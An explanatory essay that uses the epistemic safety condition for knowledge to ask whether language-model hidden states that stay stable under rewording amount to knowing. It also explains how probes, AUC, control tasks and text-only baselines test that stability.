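# When a language model's hidden states hold steady and its answers do not: which one decides whether it knows

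## Safety, belief, assertion and what a probe reads

In epistemology, a lucky guess does not count as knowledge, and on one well-known account, a correct belief is lucky if the believer could easily have been wrong. A language model that answers one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly looks, on that account, like a lucky guesser. But researchers can also examine the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, and these sometimes contain the correct answer when the output does not.

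Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found a case of this kind in a simple counting task. The prompt contains the word "apple" ten times in a row and asks the model to count it. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, answered 14. When Venkatesh phrased the request in four other ways, two phrasings produced the correct answer, 10, and two produced 8. The differences came from the wording, since the model always output its top-scoring candidate and repeated runs gave identical results. The failure is not universal. Two models of the Qwen2.5 family count the apples correctly, and so does Llama-3.2-3B when commas separate the words.

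The count looked much steadier inside the model. Venkatesh trained a probe, a small statistical model that predicts the count from the language model's hidden states. Its predictions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the count through the early and middle stages of the computation, and for 93% at the last stage. Venkatesh ran the probe only on the original phrasing, but suppose the same probe, unchanged, had output 10 for all five phrasings. The correct answer would then be present in the hidden states all five times, though the model gave it only twice. Does the model know that there are ten apples?

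### The safety condition

Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a clock that shows noon and believes that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and the person has good reason for it, but most people would deny that it is knowledge. The safety condition explains why. It says that a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. A glance at the same clock a few minutes earlier or later would have produced a false belief.

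The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the versions of the condition held by the three philosophers who did most to develop it. Ernest Sosa's version is "If S were to believe P, P would be true," where S is a person and P is a proposition. He applies this to every close possible world, meaning every way things might have gone that differs only a little from the way they went. Timothy Williamson's version is "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case." He thinks our judgements about knowledge partly determine which cases count as similar, so he does not offer this as a procedure for deciding whether someone knows something. Duncan Pritchard starts from an analysis of luck and counts a belief as safe if, when formed in the same way, it stays true in all the very close cases and in most of the other nearby ones.

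Pritchard's safety condition allows an error in a fairly distant case, whereas for Sosa or Williamson, a single false belief in any close case violates it. A model that went wrong under one far-fetched phrasing in fifty might pass or fail depending on whose version we apply.

Versions of safety also differ in which propositions they cover, and this less obvious difference matters more for reworded questions. If a list contains ten apples, rewording the question doesn't change that. A model that answers 14 therefore doesn't falsely believe that there are ten. If it believes anything, it believes a different proposition. Sosa's conditional, read literally, covers only the one proposition, so a model could satisfy it while giving a different wrong answer to every other phrasing. Mathematics raises the same problem, because its truths hold in every possible world and nobody can believe them falsely.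 To solve this, Pritchard also requires that the person not form a false belief in a different proposition by the same method. One of Williamson's later formulations similarly extends to close propositions believed on close grounds. Safety applies to the apple example only in this wider form.

All three versions of safety apply to beliefs, and none mentions what the person says. A belief can be safe even if the person might easily not have formed it. For example, someone who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if she might easily have been looking at a squirrel and formed no view about the car. Safety is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, so a safe belief may fall short of knowledge for other reasons.

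### Holding the basis fixed

Sosa's early wording of the safety condition left out how the person came to the belief. The chapter *Safety*, in the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, traces how this was fixed by adding a clause that requires the belief to rest "on the same basis" in the cases being compared. The basis is the method or process that produces the belief.

Suppose a woman looks at a working kitchen clock at noon and believes that it is noon. A few minutes earlier, she nearly asked her neighbour, whose watch had stopped at twelve the day before. She would have believed him and thought, falsely, that it was noon. Without the clause, this near miss would mean that she doesn't know it is noon, which is absurd, because she looked at a clock that was right. With the clause, only cases in which she looks at the clock count. Someone who reads the correct time from Russell's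 stopped clock still doesn't know the time, because looking at that clock a few minutes later would have misled them.

There is no agreed answer to how finely a basis should be described. Williamson describes bases very finely. On his view, someone who looks at a pencil on a desk and then walks slowly backwards until it is a blur changes basis along the way, even though he would say he was looking at the pencil the whole time. If the basis stayed the same, his errors at a distance would undermine his knowledge close up. But a finer description leaves fewer cases to compare. If every exact string of words were its own basis, a model that always gives the same output to the same string would have nothing left to vary, and every correct answer it gave would be safe.

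Some philosophers reject the safety condition even when the basis of the belief is held fixed. The chapter discusses a case from Juan Comesaña, in which Andy stations Judy at a crossroads to send his guests down the left road to a party. If Michael shows up, she is to tell him the same and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. A guest who nearly came disguised as Michael hears "left" and correctly believes it. He seems to know where the party is, yet he could easily have formed the same belief from the same source and been wrong. The chapter's reply is that the guest had decided against the costume beforehand, so he doesn't wear it in any close case. If he had tossed a coin over it, we would be less inclined to call his belief knowledge. That reply seems right about the party, but it depends heavily on which cases count as close.

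### Believing and asserting

Belief is a state that can last for years without being expressed, while assertion is an act in which a speaker, at a particular moment, puts something forward to an audience as true. G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 how closely the two are linked. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, yet nobody can sensibly say it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does.

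Reading a sentence aloud has no such effect. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pupil, Robin, whose teacher asks her to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment. Robin can properly say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", because only the second half is her own assertion. A speaker may also have grounds for an assertion without believing it. Someone on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results may say that it is safe and still step back, expecting the glass to give way.

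In everyday talk about what people know, cases where belief and assertion differ are rare enough to ignore. A sincere speaker's memory supplies both the belief and the sentence, so a friend's remark that the shop shuts at six is ordinarily the best evidence of what she believes. When the two differ, as in a lie, a slip of the tongue or an actor's line, people go by the belief and would say a liar still knows where he was last night. Philosophers who wrote a safety condition for beliefs therefore had little reason to mention assertions.

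The default is missing for a language model, because its output and its hidden states can be read separately and nothing guarantees that they agree. Philosophers also dispute whether a model can assert anything at all. Zheng and colleagues' experiments on twelve models bear on this only indirectly. When Robin read the sentence aloud instead of asserting it, the share of cases in which the models accepted it rose by an average of 53 percentage points if they reasoned first and 40 if they did not, so most of them do track the difference in someone else's speech. However, their judgements seemed to come from recalled rules about Moore's paradox and did not match the models' own choices of what a speaker would say. In what follows, a model's assertion is the answer it states.

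### From text to hidden state to answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Llama-3.2-3B. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens and partly by a further calculation on that list alone. A hidden state is the list for one token at one layer, and in models of this size it contains a few thousand numbers. The hidden state that matters most for an answer is usually the one for the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the next token from that position.

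After its last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results over all tokens. The program then picks either the token with the highest score or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

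Suppose the wrong answer, "14", scores 7 and the correct answer, "10", scores 6. The output margin, the correct answer's score minus the wrong one's, is then minus 1. The wrong token is about 2.7 times as probable, and a program that always picks the top score prints 14. It would also print 14 if the margin were minus 0.01 or minus 10. When the margin is close to zero, a slight change in the scores caused by different wording can therefore change the answer while most of what happens inside the model stays the same.

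The correct answer can lose narrowly to a wrong one. When Venkatesh applied the final scoring step to the hidden states of the last few layers in a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the correct answer, "10", was among the top five candidates throughout, but "8" ranked higher. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) also compares two answers layer by layer, for a question whose correct answer is "Greek". With the original wording, the model's preference for "Greek" grows in the later layers, but one paraphrase shifts it towards "film" and another towards "English".

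### Training a probe and scoring it

To build a probe that reads truth, researchers collect statements whose truth they already know, run the model on each, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a simple classifier to these labelled examples. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number z in the state by a weight w, adds everything up with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

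score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Fitting a probe means adjusting its weights until the true examples score high and the false ones low, without changing the model itself. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) fits one such probe at every layer to tell clean problem contexts from corrupted ones, after rescaling each number in the hidden state by its average and spread in the training examples. It keeps the layer that separates the two best and sets the alarm threshold from scores on examples not used in fitting. The paper uses a simple classifier because such a classifier can succeed only where the information can be recovered from the state as a weighted sum. A more complex one might work out the answer itself.

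A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it changes only when the state moves along one direction. The state can therefore shift a long way under a new wording while the score stays the same. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, instead measure how far the whole state moves, and their examples look quite unlike the apples. When added context changed a model's answer about the Mexican municipality of Acolman from Mexico to Pakistan, the state moved towards items associated with the wrong answer. Shi, Li and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the errors, so the examples illustrate a pattern but do not show how common it is.

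What a probe learns also depends on its training examples. Most probes sort into two classes, but Venkatesh's counting probe is a regression that predicts a number. It learned from thirteen prompts that repeated "apple" between three and fifteen times. Each repetition makes the prompt one word longer, so a probe that learned only prompt length would have done just as well.

Researchers commonly grade a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. If a classifier scores three true statements at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones at 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement scores higher in all but one pair (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

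The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new wording halved all five scores, the AUC would still be 0.83, but a probe that calls everything above 0.5 true would now call all five statements false. A high AUC after rewording is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that still tends to score true statements higher than false ones may give the wrong verdict on a particular statement.

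A probe in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.998 on the answers it was trained on and 0.926 on answers to new questions, with a phrase such as "To be precise" added before each answer. Because the questions and the phrasing changed together, the figures do not show which caused the drop. The experiment also did not test rewording the questions themselves. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives the separation between the two groups of scores as √2 times the inverse normal distribution function of the AUC. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.926 puts their averages about two standard deviations apart, which leaves a fair amount of overlap.

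### Rewording in place of possible worlds

Philosophers can't observe possible worlds, so to judge whether a person could easily have been wrong, they imagine a slightly different situation and consult their intuitions about it. With a language model, an experimenter can test this more directly by changing the situation and running the model again with everything else identical. Rewording the question is the natural change to make because it leaves the meaning and the correct answer alone, so a different answer must come from the wording. The wording is often an accident, since the person who typed "count the number of times" might as easily have typed "how many". Shi and colleagues apply this method to 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, using 76,766 queries that vary the phrasing, format, surrounding context and language.

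The substitution is rough because rewording varies the question but not other things that could easily have been different, such as the model's training text.

A stricter safety condition calls for stricter scoring. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives a model credit for a question only if it is right under every paraphrase, which matches the zero tolerance of Sosa and Williamson. Scoring the proportion of correct answers, with the closest rewordings weighted most heavily, would be closer to Pritchard's view. Abstentions need separate treatment. In another example from *Hallucination-R1*, a paraphrase changed the correct answer "spanish" to "unknown". A count of correct answers marks that as a failure, but forming no belief in a nearby case does not violate the safety condition, because it is not a false belief.

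### Two things that could be safe

Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 10 to the apples question under two of the five phrasings, so only the safety of those answers is in doubt. If the safety condition applies to the hidden state, and the probe reads 10 under all five phrasings, as in the invented version of the case, then there is no false reading nearby and the model passes, as far as five phrasings can show. If the condition applies to the assertion, the model fails, because the other three phrasings draw false answers. That is more than even Pritchard would allow, unless all three are somehow remote from the phrasing that drew the true answer.

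If we apply safety to the hidden state, we assume that the model believes what the probe reads, and a classifier's success at sorting lists of numbers does not establish that. Applying safety to the assertion is also a problem, because Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard all wrote the condition for beliefs, and an assertion is an act.

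## Measuring both kinds of stability, and checking the probe

The probe's steady reading of 10 in the apple example was hypothetical. To find out whether a real model shows the same pattern, a researcher has to measure how often the answer and the reading are each correct as the wording changes. A steady reading also needs checking, because a probe can produce one without relying much on anything the model has worked out.

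### From one proposition to two scores

The measurement starts with a proposition that has a single correct answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. The subject and relation determine the questions ("What is the capital of France?", "Which city is the capital of France?"), and the object determines the acceptable answers ("Paris", "the city of Paris"). They chose relations whose answers are hard to guess, such as the author of a book or a person's spouse. This also helps when measuring stability, because a model that makes the same plausible guess every time can look stable by luck.

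Each paraphrase needs checking before use. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 model-written paraphrases, six of which broke off mid-sentence. One paraphrase made a problem easier by replacing "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3", which does a step of the reasoning for the model. *Same Question, Different Answers* criticizes earlier studies for skipping such checks, because a changed answer is not evidence against the model if the meaning of the question also changed.

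The researcher then puts every rewording to the model under the same settings and grades the answers. Some replies contain no answer, and how the researcher handles them can change the score substantially. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) put 1,200 yes-or-no questions to Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, and 113 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". The model was right 84.8% of the time if those replies count as errors, and 93.7% if they are left out. For a question about safety, such replies should be reported separately, like abstentions.

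The researcher also records a probe's reading on the same inputs. If the probe scores statements for truth, the researcher can score Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth in turn as answers to the question and take the highest-scoring answer as the reading. The probe's weights, layer and token position should stay the same for every rewording.

Retraining a probe for each style of wording shows whether true and false answers can be told apart within each style, but not whether the model represents the answer in the same way across styles. Suppose a researcher trains one probe on formally worded questions and another on the same questions in slang, and both separate true answers from false ones perfectly. The two probes may still rely on unrelated directions in the hidden states, and the formal one may be useless on slang.

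For n rewordings, let a be 1 when the model's answer is correct and 0 when it is not, and let r be 1 or 0 in the same way for the probe's reading. Then:

answer stability = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

internal stability = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Both scores count correct results rather than consistent ones, so a model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital would be perfectly consistent but have an answer stability of 0. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measures consistency instead. On average, models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for 70% to 85% of questions, and two, three or four different answers for the rest.

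Gekhman and colleagues define a finer score. For each wording, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and take the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, and they average these shares over the wordings. If a probe ranks Canberra above Melbourne and Perth but below Sydney, that wording scores two thirds, but it counts as a miss under internal stability. The same formula works on the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, so internal and external scores can be compared directly. Their experiments used only one wording per question to save computing time, so the results do not show how rewording affects the scores.

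### An invented example

Suppose a researcher writes ten rewordings of a question about the capital of Australia. The model answers Canberra to six and Sydney to four, while a fixed probe scores Canberra highest on all ten. Answer stability is 0.6 and internal stability is 1.0. On ten rewordings of the same question about New Zealand, the model answers Wellington every time, but the probe scores Wellington highest on five and Auckland highest on the other five. Answer stability is 1.0 and internal stability is 0.5.

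Totals don't show whether the answer and the reading are correct on the same wordings, so the result for each wording is worth keeping too. If each is correct on six of ten wordings, they could both be correct on the same six or on as few as two.

Any item falls into one of four groups, once the researcher has decided how high a score must be to count as stable:

| Model's answer | Probe's reading | Invented item | What could explain it |
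|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | | The model has the answer and gives it, or both scores rest on a shortcut |
| Unstable | Stable | Canberra | The model loses the correct answer on the way to its output, or the probe supplies it |
| Stable | Unstable | Wellington | The probe misses information that the model uses, or the model has a habitual reply |
| Unstable | Unstable | | The model lacks the answer, or the probe is too poor to find it |

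In the Wellington case, the probe is probably at fault. The model computes its answer from its last hidden state, so any information the answer carries about the truth was already in that state. Villuri and colleagues prove, for questions with two permitted one-word answers, that each step from the last hidden state to the answer can lose information about the truth but cannot add any. A probe that does worse than the model's own answer has therefore missed information in that state, perhaps because it reads a layer at which the model has not yet settled on an answer.

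The exception is a model that gives the same reply whatever the question. Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested. They showed it a list of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, but the model said yes to every one, even when they listed the two options in the opposite order. Its answer to any of the 600 valid conclusions would look perfectly stable but carry no information. A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

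### What ten out of ten can establish

A probe that reads ten out of ten rewordings correctly may still fail on many others. If it fails on a share f of all the rewordings the researcher might have written, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰. A probe that fails on one rewording in four would still score ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The usual 95% standard excludes only failure rates that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26, so the Canberra probe could be wrong on as many as a quarter of possible rewordings.

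Bringing the limit under 5% takes 59 successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁸ is just above it. Five out of five, as in the apple example, allows a failure rate as high as 45%. The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n after n successes in a row. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, uses it to argue that two graders who agreed on all 30 answers disagree at most 10% of the time. For a different run of 30 out of 30, Kazei gives a two-sided interval, which is wider because it allows only 2.5% at each end, and puts the true success rate at 88% or more. By that stricter method, ten out of ten allows a failure rate as high as 31%.

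The model's accuracy is even less certain, because six correct answers out of ten give a two-sided 95% interval of 26% to 88%. The evidence that the probe is more reliable than the model's answers is also weaker than it looks. The two differ on four wordings, and the probe is right on all four. If they were equally reliable, all four differences would favour the same one with probability 1 in 8. With six differences, that probability would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

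These calculations assume that the rewordings are independent draws from a larger pool. Ten rewordings that differ only in whether they include "please" are closer to one rewording than to ten. Villuri and colleagues had a similar problem, because test items built on the same logical structure tend to succeed or fail together, so they resampled whole structures when they estimated the uncertainty in their scores. Adding more questions gives a better estimate of how often the probe is stable on average, but provides little information about the single proposition about Canberra. Sosa and Williamson tolerate no false belief in a close case, so on their view no number of successes would be enough.

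### Stable for the wrong reason

Even 59 correct readings might have nothing to do with whether the model knows the answer, because probes have often already seen the test material. If a few wordings of the Australia question are among its training examples, the probe can learn to connect the hidden states they produce with Canberra. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes an error of this kind in Kirin's earlier work. Kirin had built several examples from each source item and then split the examples at random, so close relatives of the test examples ended up in the training set and inflated the results. This mistake is easy to make with rewordings. If every question has ten wordings and a researcher puts a random 80% of all wordings into training, about nine questions in ten will have wordings in both the training and test sets.

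A probe may also rely on something that no rewording changes. Every version of the question mentions Australia, and a probe could react to the country's name alone. It could also react to the answer alone, because "Canberra" is the kind of word that appears in texts about capitals. Villuri and colleagues checked how much of their probe's success came from this second source by removing the premises and leaving only the conclusion. The AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, still far above guessing. When the false conclusions were negations of the true ones, the conclusion alone gave an AUC of 0.933. When the false conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, it gave only 0.592, while the full input gave 0.915. Only the difference between the full-input and conclusion-only scores can come from checking the conclusion against its premises.

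The probe may even compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if hidden states preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe's success would then show only that the hidden states contained the question.

### Who does the sum?

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to tell these possibilities apart. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sums of two three-digit numbers and read its hidden states at the equals sign, just before it answered. The model gets only about 1% of such sums wrong, so they assembled a set of 800 balanced between correct and incorrect answers. In the late layers, three of their four types of probe identified the first digit of the true sum more than 90% of the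 time. The first digit is the right one to look at because it was wrong in all but one of 3,329 errors the model made.

The 90% covers the whole test set, including the sums that the model got right. A probe that was perfect on those would reach 90% overall while identifying the digit in only 80% of the sums that the model got wrong. The digit also takes little arithmetic to find, since it is the sum of the two numbers' first digits, plus one if the remaining digits carry over. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has the right sum even when it gives the wrong one.

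Sun and colleagues reasoned that a probe able to add would succeed at any layer where it could read the two numbers. Probes trained at layer 5 of 26 read the numbers' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the true sum reached high accuracy only in much deeper layers. This is evidence against the probes simply adding the numbers. It doesn't rule this out, because the deeper layers may also hold the numbers in a form that makes addition easier to learn from the 560 sums in the training set.

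Sun and colleagues decline to claim that their probes recover "a clean representation of the correct answer". They think it more plausible that the model holds partial, noisy information about the result and that the probe learns to refine it. If the same happens with Canberra, the hidden states favour the correct city only slightly, and the ten correct readings are partly a result of training the probe on correct labels.

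### Holding out the question

The easiest safeguard is to keep every wording of the test question out of the probe's training set. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in a way that requires this, since the scoring method can't have been fitted on the fact it scores. For example, a probe tested on Australia's capital should be trained on the capitals of other countries.

A stricter version holds out whole families of questions. The logic problems in the study by Villuri and colleagues follow 30 structures. They trained the probe on 29, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. They also chose which layer to read using only the training structures, because choosing the layer with the best test score would overstate the probe's performance. The AUC of 0.964 comes from this procedure.

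Holding out Australia from the training data prevents the probe from memorising that Australia goes with Canberra. A probe that has learned to recognise capitals in general would still pass, since it could score Canberra above Sydney without using the question. Holding out questions also can't show what a probe trained on true/false labels has learned to track, which matters for whether its reading is a belief.

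### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity.

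A probe with one extra layer of computation scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but only the linear probe's result gives much reason to think that the information comes from the model. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective by 5.4 points.

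A researcher could adapt this to the capitals by assigning each country a random city and keeping the pairing fixed across all rewordings. They would then train the same type of probe on some wordings and test it on the others. If it reliably returns the random city for Australia, the probe can memorise a city for each country name, and a steady reading of Canberra from a probe trained the same way is weak evidence.

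*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to this design. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, which is quite unlike analysing a sentence. A low score on the control task may therefore be a poor guide to how much of the real task the probe could do by itself.

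Later work designs the random labels around the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning will let a model recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe gains nothing from knowing the position. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of about 0.27 AUC. A researcher testing rewordings could similarly shuffle labels within each type of rewording.

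### Baselines that see only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives the words but not the hidden states. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence about what happens inside the model. Kazei compared probes with four such baselines on a slightly different task from the Canberra example. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly, rather than which answer is correct. The 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema, and range from well-known facts to events after the model's training data ended. The simplest baseline uses the words of the question. The second uses numerical features of the text, the third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds a label for how hard the question should be.

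For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states added little. The probe beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and by 3.0 on questions about events before the cutoff, but fell 2.5 points short on obscure facts. Results varied by 3 to 6 points between test rounds. The comparison also slightly favours the probe because its score is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of four versions. Most of what the probe could predict about the model's success was therefore predictable from the question alone, probably because hard questions look different from easy ones.

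The same test gave a very different result for Llama-3.2-3B, the model that miscounted the apples. On two other sets of factual questions, its hidden states beat the best baseline by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama's lead was still 21 and 18 points after Kazei removed the questions it had refused to answer. Model size does not seem to explain the gap, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only about 6 points on the one set where Kazei tried it. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. A baseline result for one model is therefore a poor guide to the result for another.

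When a model writes out its answer, the baseline should use that text too. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions in their own words and compared probes with a classifier that used ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be detected from the text alone. When the researchers counted an answer as correct because it shared keywords with the reference, the probe also appeared to find a signal that was largely a product of the grading.

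Comparing two answers to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as the explanation for a probe's success. Kirin used a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles to predict whether it would reach the correct answer. The probe had an AUC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. But on another 1,164 questions, that confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe did. When Kirin then paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, so it had picked up more than difficulty. However, a separate language model that Kirin trained on the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was in the visible text.

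### Near-identical questions with different answers

Rewordings leave the answer unchanged, so a complementary test makes a small change to the question that does change the answer. This test catches several of the faults at once. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, built 49 pairs of prompts that contain the same research evidence, word for word, and differ only in the question. In one pair, the evidence is that two groups of schools had followed similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before a programme began. That supports a comparison of their later sixth-grade results but is irrelevant to ninth-grade results. The probe had to choose between four labels: the evidence favours the claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or concerns something else. A pair counted only if the probe labelled both prompts correctly.

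On the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe got 21 pairs right, compared with about three for random guessing and four for the best text-only baseline. It got none right when Kong and Li removed either the evidence or the question, and it still got 21 when they trained it without any examples of the type being tested. This is good evidence that the hidden states combined the evidence with the question. The test is demanding, though, and the probe failed on more than half of the pairs.

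For Canberra, the matching question is "What is the largest city in Australia?", whose answer is Sydney. It keeps the country's name and offers the same cities to choose from. A probe that follows the question should switch to Sydney under every rewording. If it still favours Canberra, it has been responding to the country's name or the look of the word, so its ten out of ten is not evidence that the model knows the capital.

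## Whether the internal reading survives rewording

The Canberra example assumed that a fixed probe reads the right city under every wording while the model's answer changes. Experiments on this assumption give conflicting results, partly because they change the wording by very different amounts. Slight rewording hardly changes the internal reading, but drastic rewording degrades it along with the output, sometimes more slowly and sometimes at least as fast.

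### Adding words before the answer

The most favourable result comes from a control experiment in *The Confidence Manifold*, which uses the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer appears in five versions: on its own, or after "The answer is", "To be precise", "In other words" or "Simply put". The researchers ran all 8,170 versions through Qwen2-7B and measured how much of the spread among the hidden states came from the phrasing.

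The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, was 243 among the five versions of the same answer. Between correct and incorrect answers it was 4,224, about 17 times as large. If the probe had merely learned to recognise a style of answering, the two figures should have been similar.

This is a very mild test of rewording, though. The prefix leaves the wording of both the question and the answer unchanged, and the probe reads the state at the last token, which is the same in all five versions. The researchers also measured variance only along a few directions, chosen because correct and incorrect answers differ strongly there, which helps make the second figure large.

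*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studies five models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. It fits a direction in the hidden states on the original TruthfulQA questions, where the AUC is at least 0.9997. It then applies the same direction to 106 held-out questions reworded in three ways: by replacing words, by restructuring the sentence, and by translating it into another language and back. The AUC falls to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and every kind of rewording. With so few questions, the lower end of that range can't be distinguished from guessing.

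The results suggest that a probe with a near-perfect score can fail when a few words are swapped, but there are reasons to doubt that the figures carry over to ordinary models. Replacing words hurt the probe as much as translating the text into another language and back, which is odd if rewording gradually weakened its ability to detect meaning. The near-perfect starting score is also odd, because probes in *The Confidence Manifold* reached 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA. The direction may have picked up some trace of the extra training that shows only with the original text.

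*The Confidence Manifold* reports a similar failure when the style of question changes. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had an average AUC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. On a fourth set, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, worse than guessing, even though probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The directions learned from the two sets were almost at right angles to each other. Training a single probe on several sets raised its AUC on an unseen set to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. Someone who wants a fixed probe for reworded questions would therefore do well to train it on many styles of question.

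### Typos, Yoda and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and altered the text much more heavily. They added increasing amounts of typos or stray punctuation to true and false statements. They also rearranged the statements into Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), translated them into French and Spanish, and negated them.

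They trained a new probe for each altered set because a fixed probe's failure may come from the probe rather than the model. A failure after retraining is more informative. If a probe can't sort misspelt statements even after training on them, a probe of the same kind trained on clean statements is unlikely to do better.

To compare alterations as different as typos and translation, Haller and colleagues needed a common scale of strangeness. They used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a piece of text:

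perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(token) over all N tokens)

P(token) is the probability the model gave each token, given the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every token 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Text unlike anything in the model's training data should have high perplexity. Haller and colleagues tested this with OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public, and found that perplexity was higher when the text's word sequences were rarer in that data.

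They then plotted the AUC for each altered set against its average perplexity and fitted a straight line. A flat line would mean that the reading holds up however strange the text becomes, while a steeper downward slope would mean that it degrades faster.

Their clearest comparison between internal and external readings uses Llama 3.1 8B on a set of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. They read the hidden states with a linear probe and with a small neural network. For the external reading, they used P(True), in which they showed the model six examples, asked whether a statement was true or false, and compared the probabilities of the two replies. On the unaltered statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the network and −0.64 for P(True).

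The three readings began at about the same level and were tested on the same altered statements, so their rates of decline can be compared. The probes lost their ability to sort true from false about 70% as fast as the model's own verdicts did, which supports the idea that hidden states are steadier than answers. But the probes also got worse, so the evidence supports only a difference of degree, and a probe that reads every rewording correctly would be an exception.

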